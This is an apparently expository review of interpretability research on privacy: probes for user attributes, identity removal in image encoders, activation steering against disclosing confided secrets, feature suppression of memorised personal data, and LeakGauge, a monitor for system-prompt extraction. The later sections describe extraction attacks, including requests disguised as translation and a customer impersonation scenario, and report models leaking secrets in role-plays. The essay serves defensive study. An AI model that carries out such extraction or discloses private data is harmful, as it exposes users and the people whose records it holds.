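No published experiment appears to cover the whole bank example, from a model's representation of who is writing to an edit that prevents a leak. Researchers have studied the parts separately. They have read users' attributes from activations, removed facial identity from image models, steered language models that reveal secrets from their prompts, and tried to suppress personal data that models memorised in training.

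### Age, gender, education and status

The best-known evidence that chatbots represent their users comes from *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024). Chen, Wu and colleagues trained linear probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat 13B. They had no suitable collection of real conversations, so they had two language models write 13,900 conversations, each with a user of a given type. The reading probes used the activation at the end of an added sentence such as "I think the age of this user is", while the control probes used the activation at the last token of the user's own message.

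The researchers then steered the model along each probe's direction while it answered 30 questions per attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They counted an intervention as successful if GPT-4 could tell, for example, which of two answers came from steering toward "female" and which toward "male". In one conversation, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After the researchers set the user's status to low, it said there were no direct flights.

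In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested how much of the probes' accuracy could be explained by the wording of the conversations. Garg trained a simple classifier on counts of short sequences of words and letters, without using a language model.

| | Age | Gender | Education | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading probe, accuracy | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Control probe, accuracy | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
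| Garg's wording-only classifier, accuracy | 98% | 92% | 97% | 96% |
| Steering with the reading probe, success | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Steering with the control probe, success | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

The wording-only classifier does about as well as the reading probes and better than the control probes. The conversations were easy to classify because the language models had instructions to make each user's attribute show. When Garg trained the classifier on one model's conversations and tested it on the other's, accuracy fell to 76–90%, so the classifier had partly learned the writing style of the model that played the user. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracy neither establishes nor rules out that Llama-2-Chat represents its user.

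Probes that detect whether a statement is true pass this check. A wording-only classifier trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations scored 49%, no better than guessing, while the published probes scored 97%.

Garg's result doesn't affect the steering experiments, which are separate evidence. But they have their own weakness, because a direction that only made the model write more about dresses would pass GPT-4's test even if it had nothing to do with the user.

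In their talk *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2024), who also worked on the dashboard study, described a better check on the probes. They compared "I have a Rolls-Royce car" with "George told me his friend has a Rolls-Royce car", and repeated this for brands from Kia upwards. A linear classifier that adds up evidence from separate words would respond to the brand equally in both sentences, whereas a probe that tracks the user should respond much more when the user owns the car. They took their results as evidence that the language model has a model of the user.

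Later researchers have also used conversations with real people. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) reports that probes on Gemma and Llama models beat random and majority-class guessing for nearly all the attributes and datasets tested, at least in some later layers. These baselines are much easier to beat than a text classifier, so the result doesn't settle Garg's question.

Even a genuine representation may have no effect on what the model does. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), probes identified the gender of the name at the end of a message with at most 72% accuracy (chance is 50%), and the name had no effect on the model's answers. Probes identified the gender-associated style of the message almost perfectly, and the style did change the answers. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), mentioning the user's race or gender changed the model's internal estimate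 of the user's expertise but had little effect on the reading level of its answers. Socioeconomic status changed both.

When Ben poses as Ana, he copies her style and signs her name. If identity works like gender in the first of these studies, the style would matter more than the name.

### From attributes to a person

The dashboard study divided users into four age groups, two genders, three levels of education and three levels of status, which makes 72 combinations. A bank with a million customers would have about 14,000 in each combination on average. The probes also make mistakes, and if their errors were independent, they would get all four attributes right only 86% of the time. Such probes might detect that the person writing seems to be 15 when the account's owner is 70, but they couldn't distinguish between two customers in the same groups.

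The closest experiment on identity itself, *From Measurement to Mitigation* (George, Yeh and colleagues, 2026), removed facial identity from four image encoders, which are models that turn a picture into a vector. All the authors work at Persona Identities, an identity-verification company, so they have a commercial interest in encoders that find similar images without recognising faces.

Their method has three steps.

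1. Average the vectors of each person's pictures, and subtract the average over all people.
2. Stack the results as columns of a matrix, and take its r strongest directions, U.
3. Replace every vector z with (I − UUᵀ)z, and rescale it to length 1.

They removed 256 dimensions from DINOv2 and 192 from the other encoders. To test the effect, they trained a linear method to decide whether two pictures show the same person, and tested it on 80 people who were not in its training data. They set the threshold so that only about one in 10,000 pairs of different people would count as a match. The table shows the percentage of same-person pairs that the method correctly matched on two collections of photographs, CelebA and VGGFace2. The last column gives accuracy at classifying ordinary images, as a percentage of accuracy before the edit.

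| Encoder | CelebA, before | CelebA, after | VGGFace2, before | VGGFace2, after | Image accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 19.8 | 13.0 | 14.1 | 2.3 | 98.3 |
| DINOv2 | 5.7 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 100.1 |
| DINOv3 | 6.8 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 0.5 | 97.3 |
| SSCD | 9.8 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 85.4 |

Most of these encoders held little usable information about identity even before the removal. For comparison, ArcFace, a dedicated face-recognition model, recognised 94% of the pairs on CelebA and 80% on VGGFace2. After the removal, CLIP still recognised 13% of the pairs on CelebA, while random guessing at this threshold would recognise 0.01%. George and colleagues' description of the results as near chance therefore doesn't fit CLIP. The CelebA figures are imprecise because the test had only about 6,400 pairs of different people, too few to measure an error rate of one in 10,000.

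A subspace that George and colleagues fitted to one collection usually worked on the other. In one of the exceptions, with only one training picture per person, the subspace from CelebA raised CLIP's match rate on VGGFace2 from 3.5% to 13.0%. A small nonlinear classifier also did much worse after the removal, but George and colleagues do not treat this as a guarantee against stronger classifiers.

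The most encouraging result is that CLIP kept 98.3% of its image accuracy after the edit removed 192 of the 512 dimensions in its vectors. However, a subspace that distinguishes a bank's real customers may not be very small. Four customers fit into a plane, but the averages of 320 people can span up to 319 dimensions, and removing 192 did not remove all of CLIP's identity information.

### When a disclosure is appropriate

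Contextual integrity, a theory Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, judges a disclosure by whether the flow of information suits the situation, not only by who receives it. It describes each flow by five parameters: whose information it is (the data subject), who passes it on (the sender), who receives it (the recipient), what kind of information it is, and on what terms it passes (the transmission principle), such as consent or a promise of secrecy. A doctor may discuss a patient's depression with a specialist to plan treatment, but not with friends at a dinner party, because the recipient and the terms are different.

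Haoran Wang, Li Xiong and Kai Shu applied this theory to language models in *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* They wrote 500 pairs of practices like the doctor's, one appropriate and one not, and put each practice into a prompt that ended "From a privacy standpoint, this practice is". They recorded the activations at the last token in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At the best layer, a linear probe separated the two kinds of practice perfectly.

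Wang, Xiong and Shu also tried to find the difference without a trained classifier. They subtracted one activation from the other in each pair and took the principal components of the differences. On CONFAIDE, an existing benchmark of privacy scenarios, the first component had an AUROC of 0.43, slightly worse than guessing. Three components reached 0.77, and five or ten did slightly worse than three. They conclude that a single direction can't represent privacy norms.

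However, their linear probe, which reads only one direction, reached 0.84 on the same benchmark after training only on the artificial pairs. This suggests that one direction can be enough to read the norm, but that the first principal component is the wrong one.

This may be partly because they subtracted the average difference before looking for components, and the average difference can be exactly what separates the two groups. Suppose the differences between appropriate and inappropriate practices are (1, 3) for half of the pairs and (1, −3) for the rest. The first coordinate is always 1, so it separates the groups perfectly. Subtracting the average, (1, 0), leaves (0, 3) and (0, −3), so the first principal component is the second coordinate, which is useless for separating the groups. On the artificial pairs, the first component still exceeded 0.90 in deep layers, so the subtraction can't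 have removed the whole signal there.

### Models that disclose what they can judge

Wang, Xiong and Shu next tested Llama 3.1 8B in 200 role-plays. In one, the model plays Cameron, whose friend Alex has confided an eating disorder and asked for secrecy. At a team lunch, a colleague asks Cameron whether Alex is all right. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer revealed the secret.

The model leaked information in 85 of the 200 role-plays (42.5%). Sharing the information was appropriate in half of the role-plays, so if the judge counted only improper disclosures as leaks, the model leaked in 85 of the 100 where it should have withheld it.

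The paper describes this as a gap between the model's awareness of privacy and its behaviour. But the probe read activations from prompts for a judgement about privacy, whereas the role-plays called for a natural reply to a colleague. The model may compute the judgement only when prompted for it. To show that the model represents the norm while disclosing private information, researchers would have to decode the norm from its activations during the role-play. Differences in wording could also explain the perfect score on the artificial pairs, as they could for the user-attribute probes, although they less easily explain the transfer to CONFAIDE.

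Wang, Xiong and Shu wrote 1,500 more prompts to separate the parameters of contextual integrity, varying the information type, the recipient or the transmission principle while holding the other two fixed. For each parameter, which took five values, they found a four-dimensional subspace that distinguished those values. A classifier identified a parameter's values almost perfectly from that parameter's subspace, but its accuracy was only about 20%, or chance level, from the other two subspaces.

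The second half of this result is more informative. The researchers appear to have fitted each subspace to the same 500 prompts they tested it on. Activations in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 dimensions, which is enough to separate almost any five groups perfectly when there are so few examples.

### Steering along three directions

To reduce leakage, Wang, Xiong and Shu took one direction for each of the three parameters and added all three to the activations at several layers:

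h′ = h + α(v_type + v_recipient + v_principle),

where each v has length 1 and α sets the strength. *SALT* (2025) had earlier used a single steering vector for a related problem, in which a model withholds private data from its answer but discloses them in its reasoning.

The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on 270 confidentiality scenarios from CONFAIDE, with α = 0.5.

| Directions added | Leakage |
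|---|---|
| None | 24.1% |
| The probe's single privacy direction | 47.4% |
| Information type only | 58.5% |
| Recipient only | 62.6% |
| Transmission principle only | 53.3% |
| All three | 2.6% |

Pushing the model along any one of the three directions more than doubles leakage, but pushing it along all three nearly eliminates it. Wang, Xiong and Shu explain that the unedited model already follows the norm in part, and that pushing it along one direction disrupts this partial compliance, while pushing it along all three covers the whole norm.

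A less favourable explanation is that the combined edit damages the model. A test for this used 200 ordinary instructions unrelated to privacy, with GPT-4o-mini rating the answers from 1 to 5.

| Steering | Strength α | Leakage on CONFAIDE | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24.1% | 4.58 |
| Probe's direction | 0.5 | 47.4% | 4.13 |
| Probe's direction | 1.0 | 21.9% | 1.07 |
| All three | 0.5 | 2.6% | 1.04 |
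| All three | 1.0 | 0.0% | 1.00 |

At the strength that cuts leakage to 2.6%, helpfulness is almost at the bottom of the scale, and coherence falls from 4.76 to 2.53. A model that no longer answers questions will also disclose little private information. The authors call the loss of quality manageable because a lower strength already reduces leakage to 2.6%, but that is the strength at which helpfulness collapsed.

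However, damage may not be the whole explanation, because the probe's direction at full strength harmed helpfulness about as much (1.07 compared with 1.04) and still left 21.9% leakage. The combined edit is also larger than any single one at the same α, since three perpendicular vectors of length 1 add up to a vector of length 1.73. A test with random directions of the same total length would help separate these explanations, but the study reports none.

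The study's own 200 role-plays raise the same doubt. With α = 1, leakage fell from 42.5% to 5% in some parts of the study and 0.5% in others. Only 0.5%, or one leak in 200, fits the stated reduction of 98.8%; a fall to 5% would be a reduction of 88.2%. The judge rated 90% of these answers appropriate, but at the same strength the model's answers to ordinary instructions scored 1.00 for coherence, the minimum. Either the edit damages role-play answers far less than answers to other tasks, or the judge accepted broken answers because they didn't disclose the private information.

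The method also worked better on some models than on others. PrivaCI-Bench, the second benchmark in the table below, concerns data handling that privacy laws prohibit.

| Model | CONFAIDE, no steering | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | PrivaCI-Bench, no steering | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 18.0% | 15.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.5% | 33.0% | 15.2% | 16.5% | 12.7% | 12.0% |
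| Mistral 7B | 25.9% | 5.2% | 1.9% | 10.7% | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 23.7% | 27.4% | 43.3% | 22.5% | 18.7% | 19.3% |

In Llama 2, stronger steering nearly doubled leakage on CONFAIDE, which a developer would not have expected from testing only the other three models.

Contextual integrity has five parameters, so Wang, Xiong and Shu also added directions for the sender and the data subject. In Llama 3.1, leakage on the role-plays then fell only to 16.0%. On CONFAIDE, the five directions did better than three at α = 0.5, with no leaks, but worse at α = 1, with 16.7% leakage. In Llama 2, the five directions raised leakage on the role-plays from 52% to 88%.

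The authors conclude that the two extra directions add noise, but their results suggest a broader problem. In the first experiment, steering Llama 3.1 along the information-type direction alone lowered leakage on the role-plays from 42.5% to 23.0%. In the second, they refitted that direction on new prompts, and steering along it alone raised leakage to 50.0%. The extra parameters can't be the direct cause, because neither test added their directions. A principal component has no natural sign, so refitting could have reversed it, or the researchers may have steered different layers the second time. In either case, the effect of the information-type direction depended on how they fitted it.

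### Personal data from training

A model can also leak data it memorised in training, even if they appear nowhere in its prompt. An earlier method, PrivacyScalpel, used sparse autoencoders to find and suppress features for personal data. It reportedly cut the leakage of email addresses from 5.15% to zero while keeping more than 99.4% of the model's performance. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such edits really target personal data.

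They trained three models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on invented clinical notes that each ended with a patient's name, ID number, phone number and email address. They also trained sparse autoencoders at three layers of each model. With four types of data, this gave 36 cases. In each case, they chose the feature whose suppression most reduced the probability of the correct data, and then edited the activations on new patients:

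h′ = h − 2zd,

where d is the feature's direction and z is its strength. This reverses the feature's contribution, like the flip test for a subspace.

Suppression looked successful in 17 of the 36 cases, because the average log-probability of the correct data fell by at least 0.3. A drop of 0.3 cuts the probability of each token by about a quarter on average. An edit that disrupts the model in general also lowers the probability of the correct data, so Lee and colleagues repeated each edit with random directions of the same size. They also measured how far the correct tokens fell in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. To pass, a feature had to lower both the probability and the ranking, with at least five times the effect of a random direction on each.

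Only one case passed, the feature for names at layer 16 of Llama 3.1. Its effect on log-probability was about 2,000 times that of random directions, and the model's accuracy on three knowledge tests changed by at most one point. For names at layer 20 of Gemma 2, the chosen feature lowered the log-probability by 2.8, while random directions lowered it by 7.5. Twenty other directions from the same autoencoder had larger effects than the chosen one. Three cases would have passed if the test had required only twice the effect of a random direction.

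In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues chose features by how often they were active just before the personal data, so that the choice did not depend on the measure of success. They then measured how much of the difference in log-probability between text containing the real data and text containing a substitute remained after they removed one feature. Of the 150 features in cases where this difference was large enough to study, removing 146 worked no better than removing random directions.

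In this count, a feature was no better than random if removing it left between half and twice the difference that a random edit left, so even a feature responsible for 40% of the difference would have counted. The averages were much closer than this range allows. For email addresses in Gemma 2, the remaining difference was 2.50 after removing a feature and 2.57 after a random edit. None of the 45 email features stood out, and these are the most relevant because only email addresses showed clear memorisation in all three models.

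Removing features one at a time also can't detect information that several of them share. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that editing several features, or whole pathways, might work better. Marchyok, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models*, found that some directions make models more likely to disclose memorised personal data, and that projecting them out reduces disclosure.

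The steering study and the suppression study don't contradict each other, because they address different problems.

| | Wang, Xiong and Shu | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where the private data are | In the prompt | In the model's weights |
| What causes a leak | The model misjudges whether to share | The model recalls the data |
| The edit | Adds three directions to every activation at several layers | Reverses or removes one autoencoder feature at one layer |
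| The measure | Another model's verdict on whole answers | Probability and ranking of the correct data |
| The main comparison | A single privacy direction | Random directions of the same size |

The suppression study shows why the missing control in the steering study matters. In almost half of the suppression cases, the edit appeared to succeed by the usual measure, but it failed the stricter test in all but one of those. Wang, Xiong and Shu's edit may do better, since it combines several directions and affects a judgement rather than a memory, but their experiments can't rule out the same problem.

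### Estimating the risk before the answer

To prevent a leak, a monitor must give a warning before the model has written the private data. *The Model's Tell* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces LeakGauge, a monitor that does this without reading activations. It protects two kinds of hidden text: the instructions a company gives its chatbot and the documents a chatbot retrieves to answer a question.

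LeakGauge adds a sentence to the end of the input, such as "Based on the above, I will give my system prompt". The model computes how probable each word of this sentence is, without writing the sentence itself, and a network with fewer than 500 parameters turns these probabilities into a risk score. The model can then discard the sentence and answer as usual.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on eleven models with between 8 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters. On attacks and protected texts that they had not used in training, the AUROC was at least 0.944 for every model. Replacing the added sentence with a suggestion to plan a weekend trip lowered the AUROC by 0.178 on average. A version that used the opening words of the protected text did worse than the general sentence about disclosure. On Llama 3.1 8B, that version's AUROC fell from 0.923 to 0.647 when the protected text was in Japanese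 instead of English, while the general sentence's AUROC stayed above 0.95 in all six languages.

They also linked the risk score to the model's activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, they computed a direction by subtracting the average activation for failed attacks from the average for successful ones. Adding this direction generally raised both the risk score and the amount of protected text in the answer, and subtracting it lowered both, although the monitor never reads this direction.

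At a threshold that flags 5% of harmless requests, LeakGauge detected 96.3% of attacks, compared with 94.7% for an earlier probe that reads activations. LeakGauge added 10 milliseconds per request, while the probe added 71 and needed a second copy of the model in the setup tested. Reading a subspace is therefore not always the most practical way to monitor a model.

LeakGauge would be less useful for the bank's problem. Zhang and colleagues trained it to separate attacks from harmless requests, and their attacks either ask for the hidden text directly or disguise the request as another task, such as translation. Ben, posing as Ana, asks for "my account record", as Ana would. If attacks were as rare as the leaks in the earlier example, only about one in 520 alarms would be real.

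### The five premises of the bank example

The first premise is that disclosure depends on a variable inside the model, in this case the user's inferred identity. The dashboard study supports a weaker claim, that the attributes a chatbot infers about a user affect its answers. The results with signed names show that a model can represent something about the user without using it. None of these experiments changed the user identity a model had inferred and then counted disclosures. A test of the premise would keep the request the same, swap only the identity component of the activations from one user to another, and compare the result with random swaps of the same size.

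The evidence is mixed on the second and third premises, that the subspace is small and stable and that researchers can find it. The facial-identity subspace mostly carried over between two collections of photographs, but it had at least 192 dimensions. The information-type direction in the steering study reversed its effect after refitting.

On the fourth premise, LeakGauge shows that signals inside a model can distinguish attacks from harmless requests before the model answers. The bank needs to tell Ana from a convincing impostor, which is harder and may be impossible from the text alone.

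In terms of contextual integrity, the person typing is the recipient and the owner of the record is the data subject. Disclosure is appropriate if they are the same person, or if the owner has given permission. A fixed steering vector can make the assistant more cautious with everyone, but it can't represent whether the recipient and the data subject are the same person. This may be another reason adding a direction for the data subject didn't help.

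The fifth premise, that little else depends on the subspace, held for the name feature in Llama 3.1 and for three of the four image encoders, but failed badly for the three-direction steering. In the successful cases, the tests of general ability didn't require the information that the edit removed. A model can classify pictures of dogs without recognising faces, but the bank's assistant can show Ana her own record only if it can identify her.
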